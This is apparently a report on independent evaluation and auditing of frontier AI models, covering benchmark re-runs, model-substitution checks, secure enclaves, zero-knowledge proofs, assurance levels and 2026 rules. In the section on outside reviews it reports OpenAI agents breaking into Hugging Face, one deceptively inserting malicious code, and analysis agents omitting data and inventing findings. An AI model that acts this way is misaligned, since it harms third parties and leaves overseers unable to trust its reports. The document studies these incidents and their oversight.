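The cost excludes whole countries as well as small groups. Adan and colleagues cite a UN estimate that only 5% of Africa's AI talent has adequate computing power. They examined 12 African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025 and found that local researchers often supplied data, language skills and tasks while institutions elsewhere controlled the computing and the overall design. Projects that controlled the design but not the infrastructure were at best partly independent.

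Adan and colleagues found a similar division of work in three joint tests by an international network of government institutes. Singapore and Britain led the 2025 test of agents. Kenya's institute wrote new tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation and translated data into Kiswahili, and its staff are co-authors of the report, but Adan and colleagues found no record of it running any models. This doesn't prove that the institute lacked the means to run them, but the institute might not have been able to repeat the test if it had doubted the result.

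Free credits let more people take part in testing, but the company that grants them can set the terms and stop renewing them. Researchers who probe a commercial model without permission risk legal threats or the loss of their accounts, so some have called for a "safe harbour" to protect good-faith work. Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, expects tighter security to make outside access harder, and calls for new technical systems and agreed procedures to preserve independent scrutiny.

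When access is expensive to provide, developers tend to favour evaluators they already know. A company with room for four teams will probably choose groups whose staff have worked securely before, and the experience those groups gain helps them get chosen again. Developers or a public fund could reserve some places and computing for newcomers. They could also have a second group repeat part of each assessment, so that it gains experience and checks the first group's work.

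## Re-running a developer's test on the right model

An independent evaluator can check a developer's score most directly by running the same test again. The second score is useful only if the evaluator knows that both scores came from the same model and can distinguish a real difference between them from chance variation.

### Developers' scores and outside scores

Few public pairs of scores come from the same tasks, harness and checkpoint. The pairs in this table are also not a random sample, because people write more about gaps than about agreement.

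| Benchmark | System and date | Developer's score | Outside score | What differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (198 science questions) | Several models, 2025 | Various | About the same, according to Epoch AI | Prompts and settings |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Land's solver, 2026 | 76.1% | 72.9% (ARC Prize) | Public tasks; semi-private tasks |
| Virology Capabilities Test | o3, spring 2025 | 59% | 44% (SecureBio) | One correct option; several correct options |
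| FrontierMath | o3, December 2024 and April 2025 | About 25% | About 10% (Epoch AI) | Task version, and probably the computing, harness and model |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-5.6 Sol, 2026 | 38.3% | 7.8% (ARC Prize) | Public games with OpenAI's preferred settings; secret games in the Standard harness |

The agreement on GPQA Diamond is reassuring, because testers run the test in many ways. Popular testing programs word the prompt differently and set the temperature anywhere from 0 to 1. When Epoch AI varied both for OpenAI's gpt-oss, the average score ranged from 74% to 80%, a spread that chance could explain because the test has only 198 questions. But outside scores aren't always fully independent of the developer's. Evaluators who reach an open model through a hosting company often adjust their set-up until it reproduces a known score, so they look for faults when their score is too low but have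 little reason to when it matches.

Land's two scores are also compatible. With 120 tasks in each set, the 3.2-point gap between them is smaller than its standard error of about 5.6 points. The other three gaps are large, but in each case the outsider used different tasks or a different answer format, so these gaps don't show whether the developer ran its own test correctly.

### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

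When OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, it reported a score of about 25% on FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark it had funded. It got that score with a setting that let the model use a lot of compute. After OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch AI measured a score of about 10%.

Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used a stronger harness or allowed more computing. They also used different versions of the benchmark, with 180 problems in OpenAI's and 290 in Epoch AI's. Chance is very unlikely to explain the 15-point gap, which is about four standard errors with sets of that size. If the later version included all the earlier problems, the change of version can't explain the whole gap either, because a score of 25% on 180 problems means 45 solved, while 10% on 290 means only 29.

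The model had also changed. ARC Prize, which had tested a preview of o3 in December, said the released version was a different model, tuned for chat and use in products. The preview scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1, and 87.5% with far more computing. The released o3 scored 53% at medium reasoning effort. An OpenAI employee said the company had optimised the released version for speed and everyday use.

OpenAI's December chart also included a lower score for o3 using less computing power. That score was close to what Epoch AI later found, so both organizations' figures may well be accurate. But headlines reported the 25% score, and anyone who expected the released model to match it overestimated its performance by a factor of 2.5.

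### Comparing two runs task by task

Suppose a developer reports that its model solved 80 of 100 tasks, and an outsider who runs the same tasks gets 72. If the outsider knows only the totals, the 8-point gap has a standard error of about 6 points. Two runs with the same underlying success rate would differ by at least that much about 18% of the time, so chance alone could explain the gap.

The result for each task gives a clearer answer:

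| | Outsider's run solved it | Outsider's run failed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's run solved it | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Developer's run failed it | 2 | 18 | 20 |
| Total | 72 | 28 | 100 |

The two runs agree on 88 tasks, so the gap comes entirely from the other 12. If both runs had the same chance of solving each task, each disagreement would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The probability that 12 tosses split 10–2 or more unevenly, in either direction, is

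$$p = 2 \times \frac{\binom{12}{0}+\binom{12}{1}+\binom{12}{2}}{2^{12}} = \frac{158}{4096} \approx 0.04$$

Statisticians call this the exact McNemar test. It can give very different *p*-values for the same totals. If the outsider's run had lost 20 tasks and gained 12, the scores would still be 80 and 72, but *p* would be about 0.22.

A *p* of 0.04 justifies an investigation but doesn't prove anything is wrong. An outsider who re-runs 25 benchmarks should expect about one result like this even if every developer's score is sound. The ten lost tasks are the best place to start. If seven of them timed out, for example, the outsider can re-run them with a longer time limit.

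### Honest reasons for a real gap

A difference too large for chance may come from how the outsider accessed the model. OpenAI reports gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from using its newer interface, which stores more of the conversation, instead of the older one that many companies imitate. Epoch AI adds that scores can be affected by the software that runs the model, outdated templates for formatting conversations and, slightly, how engineers divide the model among chips. An open model's developer usually offers a reliable service of its own, but evaluators with secret tasks may prefer another host that protects their data better.

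Most of these problems lower the outsider's score, so a modest gap in the developer's favour is normal even when everyone is honest. An outside score well above the developer's is more informative, because a faulty connection seldom helps a model solve a task. Once reviewers have ruled out cheating and leaked answers, the most likely explanation is that the developer put less effort into elicitation. On a test of dangerous abilities, a higher outside score is more worrying than a lower one.

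### Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena

Matching every setting doesn't help if the developer tested a different model from the one it released. In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised a Chatbot Arena score of 1,417, which put it second on the leaderboard. Meta disclosed in the announcement's small print that the score belonged to an "experimental chat version". That unreleased version wrote long, enthusiastic answers with plenty of emojis. When Arena added the downloadable version, it ranked 32nd.

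Arena had measured both models correctly, but readers wrongly assumed that the model Meta advertised was the one it had released, and Meta's presentation encouraged that assumption. Arena later began asking some developers to confirm in writing that they will release the identical model. This makes such a switch riskier but doesn't let outsiders check whether the models match.

### Comparing the outputs of two interfaces

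An evaluator who tested a model before release can compare the model's earlier replies with new ones from the public interface. Suppose the evaluator has ten replies to each of 25 prompts and collects ten more to each after the release. A program measures how much the replies to each prompt differ, for instance by counting the characters that don't match. If both interfaces serve the same model, the old replies should differ from the new ones no more than replies from the same interface differ from each other.

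To find out how large a gap chance can produce, the program shuffles the "old" and "new" labels within each prompt 1,000 times and recalculates the gap each time. If only ten of the shuffled gaps are as large as the real one, identical models would produce such a gap about 1% of the time.

The method works much less well if the provider switches models for only some requests. Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of replies that come from another model. A common measure of the gap, the squared maximum mean discrepancy, then shrinks to

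$$D_{\text{mixed}} = \varepsilon^2 D_{\text{full}}$$

If 20% of the replies come from another model, the gap is 4% of its full size, and the evaluator needs roughly 25 times as many replies to detect it. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) cites research in which such tests failed when the provider substituted 20% of replies or fewer.

Even a clear difference doesn't show that the weights have changed, because a new system prompt or safety filter also alters replies. A little extra training might also change how well the model attacks computers while hardly affecting its everyday answers, so it is worth re-running a sample of the original tasks on the public interface too.

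An evaluator with a copy of the weights can use a more sensitive test. Song describes TOPLOC, in which the provider records 258 bytes about the model's internal values for every 32 tokens. The evaluator runs the same text through its own copy and checks whether its values are close enough to the recorded ones. This works for open models, but few outsiders have the weights of a closed one.

### A published hash

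Before a test, a developer can publish a hash of the model's weights, just as the evaluator can publish a hash of the tasks and graders. This works for a model of any size. At 1 GB per second, a computer would need about 13 minutes to hash 800 GB of weights.

As with a task set, a matching hash doesn't prove that the tester used those files in the run, or that customers get the same weights now. If the model is closed, outsiders can't recompute the hash. The hash still gives the weights a fixed label that the stronger methods below can use.

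### A signed record from a secure enclave

A secure enclave is a part of a computer that the processor isolates from everything else, including the operating system. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory, so the machine's owner can't read it. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), the processor also keeps a running hash of the code and data that the enclave loads. The processor can sign a report of this hash with a key that others can trace to the manufacturer.

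Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, used an enclave to test a model as follows:

1. The enclave starts from a public software image and creates an encryption key. It then issues a signed report that contains the hash of the image and the key.
2. The developer and the auditor check the report. The developer encrypts the weights so that only the enclave can read them, and the auditor does the same with the tasks and test code.
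3. The enclave decrypts and hashes the files, then runs the test in a sandbox that keeps the code from interfering with the rest of the enclave.
4. The enclave releases one overall score and signs a record that links the score to the hashes of the model, tasks and code. The record goes into a public log.

When customers use the model, another enclave loads it only if its hash matches the record, then signs each reply. This would have exposed the switch in the Llama 4 case, because the experimental and downloadable versions have different hashes. The design would also suit ARC Prize, which relies on developers' promises not to store its secret tasks. However, if the enclave releases only a score, nobody can read the transcripts for signs of cheating.

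The prototype was slow. Schnabl and colleagues compressed Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, to 4 bits per weight and ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks on it.

| | Enclave on ordinary processors | Same processor cores, no enclave | Graphics chip, no enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

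The enclave cost about 48 times as much per token as the graphics chip. The paper's introduction gives 21.7 times, but that figure matches the prices for ordinary processors without an enclave. At these speeds, a trial in which the model writes 100,000 tokens would take 15 hours in the enclave and about eight minutes on the graphics chip.

The model ran at 16 bits per weight on the graphics chip, which probably explains part of its higher accuracy there. In an audit, a signed score for a compressed model may therefore understate what the full version can do. The enclave can certify that the developer made the compressed version from the full one, but not that the two perform equally well.

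Newer graphics chips also have enclaves. Song cites measurements on Nvidia's H100 in which the protection reduced throughput by 2.9% with 64 simultaneous requests and by 15.4% with one. The largest models need many chips, though, and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) warns that trusted output from a single chip may not give auditors enough information. Everyone also has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and researchers have broken into enclaves.

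Commercial services don't yet offer this kind of evidence. Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026) examined Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon and found that none offered enclave-protected use of a model through its API, although Google and Amazon sell the underlying technology. None of the four providers' evaluation tools signed their results cryptographically. Developers have their own reasons to adopt enclaves, which Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* presents as a way to protect its model weights and its users' data.

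### A zero-knowledge proof

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer show that particular weights produced a reply without revealing the weights or asking anyone to trust a chip manufacturer. The developer first publishes a commitment to the weights, similar to a hash. It then runs the model and records every intermediate value, using whole-number arithmetic because ordinary rounding can vary between machines. A program turns the calculation into equations that the recorded values must satisfy.

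The developer commits to the record as well. A hash of everything committed so far then selects random points at which the developer must show that the equations hold. The developer can't know these points in advance, so it can't prepare a false record that passes only there. Anyone can check the answers without the weights, and random numbers mixed into the proof prevent it from revealing the weights.

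A few points are enough because the program encodes the record as polynomials. Two different polynomials of degree $d$ agree at no more than $d$ points, so a false one passes a check at a random point with probability at most

$$\frac{d}{|F|}$$

where $|F|$ is the number of possible points. With a degree of 1,000 and $2^{124}$ points, that is about $5 \times 10^{-35}$.

To prove a benchmark score, the developer would supply a proof for every reply, and anyone with the tasks could grade the replies. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) measured the time and money this takes for Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. On one graphics chip, proving a sequence of 4,096 tokens took 92.5 seconds and cost about 6 cents, while 16,384 tokens took 398 seconds and cost 28 cents. Proving took 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. At those rates, proving 2,500 trials of 16,384 tokens each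 would cost $700 and take eleven and a half days on one chip. That may be affordable for short questions, but a coding trial with a budget of two million tokens could be 122 times as long as the longest sequence Solberg tested.

Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them, or only eight benchmarks of 2,500 trials each, would reveal a closed model's weights.

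Anthropic's FlashProve, released in November 2026, hides the weights. Solberg reports that it works on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400.7 billion parameters and uses about 16 billion of them for each token. Song puts the overhead at about 72 times ordinary prompt processing. By default, each proof covers only the next token after a passage of 1,024 tokens. That could be enough for a multiple-choice test in which the model answers with a single letter. At FlashProve's speed of about 111 tokens per second, 198 such questions would take around half an hour on one chip. But the model would have to answer without reasoning first, so its score might be far below its best.

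Both systems prove the output of a copy of the model converted to whole numbers. The copy's most likely next token differed from the original's at 13.7% of positions for Sable and at 6.8% and 9.4% in two tests of FlashProve. The effect on a benchmark score may be small, since the copies of the two newer Qwen models that Solberg tested scored within 1.6 points of the originals on MMLU.

Checking a random sample of the calculation is much faster than proving all of it. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the server commits to every intermediate value, which took 5.8 milliseconds for Llama-2-7B, and then reveals the values along one path through the model. An older full proof system, zkLLM, needed 388 seconds for the same model. But the quick check reveals some of the weights and can miss cheating outside the revealed path.

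Song combines sampling with hidden weights and checks the model as it normally runs, without a whole-number copy. If half of the calculation is wrong, 20 random checks will all miss it about one time in a million. With its default settings, however, the system isn't guaranteed to catch a provider that skips slightly less than half of the calculation. Song's main demonstration used a model with only 0.6 billion parameters.

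In September 2026, Ansari thought that zero-knowledge proofs of large models still needed years of research. FlashProve has since worked on a very large model, but its 72-fold overhead is too high for routine use on long tasks.

| Guarantee | What it proves | Measured cost | Largest model shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published hash | Nobody has changed the files since publication | One pass through the files | No practical limit |
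| Secure enclave | The hashed model and test produced the signed score, if the hardware is sound | About 48 times the price of a graphics chip; 3–15% less throughput in a graphics chip's own enclave | 8 billion parameters, for a complete benchmark |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The committed weights, in a whole-number version, produced the output | About 72 times ordinary prompt processing | 400.7 billion parameters |

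None of these guarantees shows that the test was valid. An agent that did nothing scored 38% on τ-bench's airline tasks, though it couldn't have changed a ticket. An enclave would still have signed that score, and a mathematical proof of the run would still have been correct.

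## Auditing a developer's claims

A secure enclave can certify which model produced a score, but neither an enclave nor a re-run can show that the developer ran other tests and left them out. An auditor can find the missing tests by examining the developer's internal records. The auditor then signs an opinion, based on a stated standard, that other people can rely on. Brundage and colleagues cite research on financial audits in which results improved when lead auditors had to sign their findings.

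### One claim from start to finish

Suppose a developer announces that its new model is "below our danger threshold" for computer attacks. The auditor first restates this as a claim that evidence could contradict. The developer's safety policy sets the threshold at a 25% success rate on 40 simulated attacks on company networks, with safeguards off, 50 million tokens per trial and the developer's best harness. The developer ran each attack five times and reports 24 successes in 200 trials, or 12%. Using the policy as the standard, the auditor will judge whether the model is below 25%, but not whether 25% is a safe threshold.

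Next, the auditor lists what the claim depends on:

| Part of the claim | Evidence to examine | What could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The final checkpoint took the test | Hashes of the weights and release records | The developer tested an earlier, weaker version |
| The model succeeded 24 times | All 200 transcripts and the grader's code | The grader missed some successes |
| The developer disclosed every run | Records of every computing job that opened the task files | A higher score is missing |
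| The harness was the best available | Harness versions and engineers' notes | The team had a better one |
| The result informed the release | Meeting minutes and the release checklist | Managers decided before the test ended |

The developer lists 12 runs of the task set on various checkpoints, but the job records show 14. One of the two missing runs crashed within minutes. The other used a new harness on an earlier checkpoint and scored 16%, compared with 11% for the usual harness on the same checkpoint. The team had filed it as an experiment and left it off the list.

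If there are too many job records to read, the auditor can take a random sample. When the auditor inspects a share $s$ of the jobs, and $H$ relevant runs are missing from the developer's list, the chance of finding at least one of them is about

$$1-(1-s)^H$$

An auditor who checks a 20% sample has a 96% chance of noticing if 15 runs are missing, but only a 20% chance if one is. Sampling is therefore much better at finding careless record-keeping than at finding a single run that somebody has hidden. A run on computers outside the company's records would not appear in the sample.

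The auditor then re-grades a random 60 of the 176 failed transcripts. In four of them, the model took over the network by a route that the grader didn't recognise. This suggests about 12 missed successes among all the failures, but there could plausibly be 25, which would raise the score to 24.5%. That is too close to the threshold, so the auditor reads the other 116 failures and finds six more successes. The corrected score is 34 out of 200, or 17%.

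Because the policy calls for the best harness, the auditor also repeats the 40 attacks on the final checkpoint using the new harness. After checking every result by hand, the auditor counts 38 successes in 200 trials, or 19%. The standard error for these exact tasks is at most 2.8 percentage points, so the model is probably below the threshold.

Auditors can interview staff about things the records don't explain. For example, an auditor might ask the engineer who built a new harness why the team didn't use it, and separately ask the manager who approved the release what the team had told her. If the engineer ran out of time but the manager was told that the team had tried everything, the company's procedures are faulty, even if the score is acceptable.

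The developer may correct factual errors in the draft, but the auditor decides on the conclusion:

> The evidence supports the company's claim for this checkpoint under its current policy. We estimate a success rate of 19%, not the reported 12%. We relied on the company's job records and did not check whether anyone had falsified them. We did not assess other models or whether 25% is a safe threshold. This opinion expires after six months, or sooner if the company trains the model further, raises the token limit or finds a better harness.

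A re-run with the original harness and grader would probably have given about 12% again. The audit found that the model was 6 points below the threshold instead of 13, so the developer should probably test its next model earlier and more thoroughly.

If the developer had refused to hand over the job records, the auditor could not have confirmed that the 12% was a fair summary of the developer's tests. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw an adverse inference when a company withholds access without a good reason, as they say auditors do in established systems such as financial auditing.

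### Four levels of assurance

Auditors in other industries tell readers whether they are giving "limited" or "reasonable" assurance. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of the most advanced developers. An AAL describes how confident readers can be in an audit's conclusion, whereas the three access levels proposed for the EU's code cover only what an evaluator gets to work with.

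| Level | Time and rough cost | Access | What the auditor could detect | What the auditor could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Several versions of a model through an API; some internal information about it | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that need sophisticated elicitation; gaps between documents and practice; any concealment |
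| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months; $1 million or more | Part of the model's internals; samples of logs; decision records; staff in several departments | Negligence; cherry-picked results; departures from policy in the areas examined | Problems elsewhere; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 (high) | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models in full; authority to examine any system or decision | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
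| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records; hardware checks; inspections at short notice | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Completely new methods of evasion |

The invented audit above is roughly AAL-2. An AAL-1 auditor would have tested the model through an API and taken the company's word that it had listed every run. An AAL-3 auditor would also try to account for all the company's computing power, so a test on unrecorded machines might show up as unexplained use. An AAL-4 auditor would assume that the company is trying to cheat, and the audit would involve several independent teams, surprise inspections and rewards for whistleblowers. Brundage and colleagues think AAL-4 may eventually be needed to verify a safety agreement between the United States and China.

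The researchers considered only AAL-1 achievable when they wrote. With further investment, they expected AAL-2 to become possible in the first half of 2026, AAL-3 perhaps in early 2027 and AAL-4 perhaps in late 2027. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for developers of advanced models and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Many of the researchers work for organisations that might carry out these audits, so they could gain from demand for them. But they acknowledge that AAL-1, the highest level outside assessors had reached by then, would not count as an audit under some other industries' standards.

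### Outside reviews in 2026

METR's June test of GPT-5.6 Sol's capabilities had much in common with an AAL-1 audit. METR had API access to the model and received OpenAI's written answers to a questionnaire, but it did not check those answers against internal records, as an AAL-2 auditor would.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers whole companies instead of single models. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company and published non-public information only with the companies' approval. METR plans to repeat the exercise periodically, whether or not a company is about to release a model, so the exercise can also cover models that only the company's staff use.

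Outsiders got a closer look at OpenAI's records after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, was under contract to METR. They investigated what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions.

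OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions. OpenAI requested the one about whether the test the agents were taking had contributed to their behaviour, and it set the dates under investigation. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, how the behaviour arose in training and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation. METR had proposed much broader access for investigations like this. According to The Decoder, METR wanted outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse training data. In the OpenAI investigation, the investigators couldn't run the model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI said it had also locked its own researchers out of that model.

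The return visits greatly improved the evidence. At first, the team had about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the team noted that this set was incomplete, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts, including some the team already had. OpenAI found these with a simple search for agents that had used the main message board on which they coordinated the attack. To test whether the new set was complete, the team picked 100 random messages from the board and looked for the transcript of each message's author. The team concluded that the agents in the set accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity, although small parts of most transcripts were missing.

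This check serves the same purpose as comparing a list of runs with the job records. Without it, readers would have had to trust OpenAI's choice of transcripts.

The team had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. Even at one million tokens each, a full-time reader at 250 words a minute would need more than 30 years to finish them. GPT-5.6 Sol agents did most of the reading and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which the team could only spot-check. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third summarised an agent's attempt to slip malicious code into a Hugging Face project but did not make clear that the agent was being deceptive.

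OpenAI made the analysis model, and about 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of it. The investigators didn't catch it lying but weren't confident that they would have noticed. Future teams could reduce this risk by using models from several developers. They could also plant transcripts with known misconduct among the real ones and count how many the analysis models miss.

METR used about $400,000 of free API credits. That alone is within Brundage and colleagues' estimate for a whole AAL-1 audit, so investigating a large incident may cost more than one would expect from their figures.

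OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work, and it limited the report to thirty verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning. The investigators say OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where the report notes it. They also disclose, more openly than most evaluators have, that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. This worry influenced their decisions about drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their main conclusions.

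The report is good evidence about what the agents did, but it is not an audit of OpenAI's claims. The investigators had six days instead of the months that AAL-2 requires, and they had no standard to judge the company against. The report relies on OpenAI's word for some facts, including that the transcripts were unredacted. The investigators also didn't see OpenAI's own report before publication or check the claims in it. Their report therefore doesn't show whether OpenAI's safeguards now work.

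The agreements that OpenAI signed in November allow more time, and Apollo's four months are long enough for AAL-2, but access may still fall short of that level. According to Mother Jones, METR suggested in October that independent researchers should ideally get about the same access to code and infrastructure, including training code, as an employee studying the same question.

### What the rules require

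Most rules on AI auditing either regulate the auditors or rely on developers to volunteer. This table draws mainly on the summary of American state laws by Kalkar and colleagues:

| Rule | Must developers hire an outsider? | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 (July 2026) | Yes, if they are large developers of advanced models | Annual independent audits concerning catastrophic risk, starting in 2028 |
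| California SB 813 (September 2026) | No | State designation of organisations that verify AI systems, required by 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | No | Registration of AI auditors by 2029 |
| Connecticut HB 5222 (May 2026) | No | A pilot in which the state can select up to five organisations to assess AI systems against its risk standards |
| White House accord (September 2026) | Only by voluntary commitment | External assessment of each company's safety controls |

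Of the states discussed here, only Illinois requires developers to undergo an audit. California's designation accredits organisations that demonstrate their expertise, independence and documented methods. It could help a customer or another state choose an evaluator, but it doesn't require developers to be evaluated. Two other bills have been proposed but have not become law. The federal FRONTIER AI Act would require an assessment every six months by organisations licensed through the Department of Commerce, and an Ohio bill would create a voluntary licence similar to California's designation.

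In Europe, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them. Developers can show compliance by signing the voluntary Code of Practice. Signatories agree to have independent evaluators test a model, unless it is at least as safe as one they have already assessed or they can't find a qualified evaluator. The code also calls for evaluations that others can reproduce. These provisions mainly cover tests of the model rather than audits of whether the company followed its own rules.

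The White House accord is mostly about companies' conduct. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) reports that the agreement is voluntary and that the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it. According to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), each company promises internal controls, an internal team to check them, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives the reports. The external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the "controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". A company could therefore pass with a model capable of devastating attacks, provided its controls worked as designed.

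According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the agreement names no common auditor or single testing method. The text says it may make sense to turn these steps into law later.

CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. They also committed to setting minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have the board committee meet by the same date. On this schedule, auditors may start work a month before the standards they need exist, and the companies will set those standards themselves.

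OpenAI says its embedded assessments support its commitments under the accord, ITPro reports. thezvi finds this plausible, even though the assessors lack the access that Altman promised. The accord doesn't specify how much access an assessor should get.

Federal testing before release is also voluntary. EY notes that an executive order formalised the opportunity for government review after CAISI signed agreements with several developers in May. Courts could force more disclosure, because a judge in a lawsuit can order a company to produce records that it would not show a visiting assessor. ITPro reports that California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

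### Objections to auditing

Many critics argue that AI has no settled standard to audit against. Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that the accord doesn't define who may conduct an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. Desai's company, Schellman, sells accredited AI audits and would benefit from stricter qualifications, but the accord does leave these questions open.

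An auditor can still check a specific claim against a company's own policy, as in the invented audit. But the company may write an easy policy. If the threshold had been 60%, the same model would have passed by 41 points, and the auditor's opinion would have been just as correct. Such audits are useful for finding broken promises, but somebody else has to judge whether the promises were good enough. Brundage and colleagues propose overseeing the auditors themselves through tiered accreditation and an "auditor of auditors" with the power to revoke it.

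There are also too few qualified people. Many experts own shares in AI developers, and excluding them all might leave the pool too small. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly holding shares in the company they audit, but let recent employees of developers do narrow technical work under someone else's direction. Accounting firms could supply people who know how to test records and internal controls, while AI evaluators supply the technical knowledge. Desai describes an early partnership between the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants and AIUC, an AI certification company, that combines an established examination of company controls with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. Such partnerships are a sensible way to add auditors quickly, as long as neither side signs opinions on work it doesn't understand.

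Auditors may also become too close to the companies they audit. In 2000, for example, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million from auditing the energy company Enron and about $27 million from other work for it. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding large debts. The United States then restricted the consulting that auditors may sell to their audit clients and created a public board to inspect audit firms.

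Some of those rules would transfer easily to AI, including cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and developers. Others, such as fee thresholds, would be harder to apply. Financial rules often treat a client as a threat to independence when it supplies more than 10% or 15% of a firm's fees, but an AI auditor with five equal clients would get 20% from each. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher threshold, and that by AAL-3 the auditor's fees should come from someone other than the audited company.

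A favourable audit can also give people false confidence. The German payments company Wirecard received clean audit opinions for about a decade before it admitted in 2020 that €1.9 billion in its accounts probably didn't exist. Its auditor reportedly went years without confirming the balances directly with the bank. An AI auditor makes a similar mistake by accepting a developer's list of test runs without checking it against an outside record. If the developer rents its computers, for example, the auditor could ask the cloud provider for the usage data.

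Better evidence won't help readers who mistake a narrow audit opinion for a general endorsement. An AAL-1 auditor might find that one model can't reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack, and a customer might conclude that the company is safe. Putting the assurance level and the exclusions beside the conclusion would reduce this risk, though headlines may still leave them out. A limited audit that states its limits is still better than the developer's word alone, but it isn't a reason to remove other safeguards.

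Finally, the model may change after the audit. According to Krywko, AI systems are evolving faster than the methods used to evaluate them. Car safety ratings also go out of date, though more slowly. Euro NCAP, an independent European programme, gave the Fiat Punto five stars in 2005 and none in 2017. The design was much the same, but the tests had become stricter and rival cars safer, so the 2005 rating would have badly misled anyone who relied on it in 2017.

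Brundage and colleagues recommend checking each part of an AI company as often as that part changes. An auditor might review the company's management once or twice a year, examine each release or serious incident when it happens, and use software to monitor the public model continuously. Testers haven't agreed on how large a change should suspend an earlier audit opinion. A rule that covered every small update would make audits expensive and almost constantly out of date.

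An expiry rule that covers only the weights would also miss some dangerous changes. In the invented audit, a new harness raised the score from 17% to 19% without further training. If an outsider later published a harness that raised it to 30%, the model would be above the threshold even though the developer had changed nothing.
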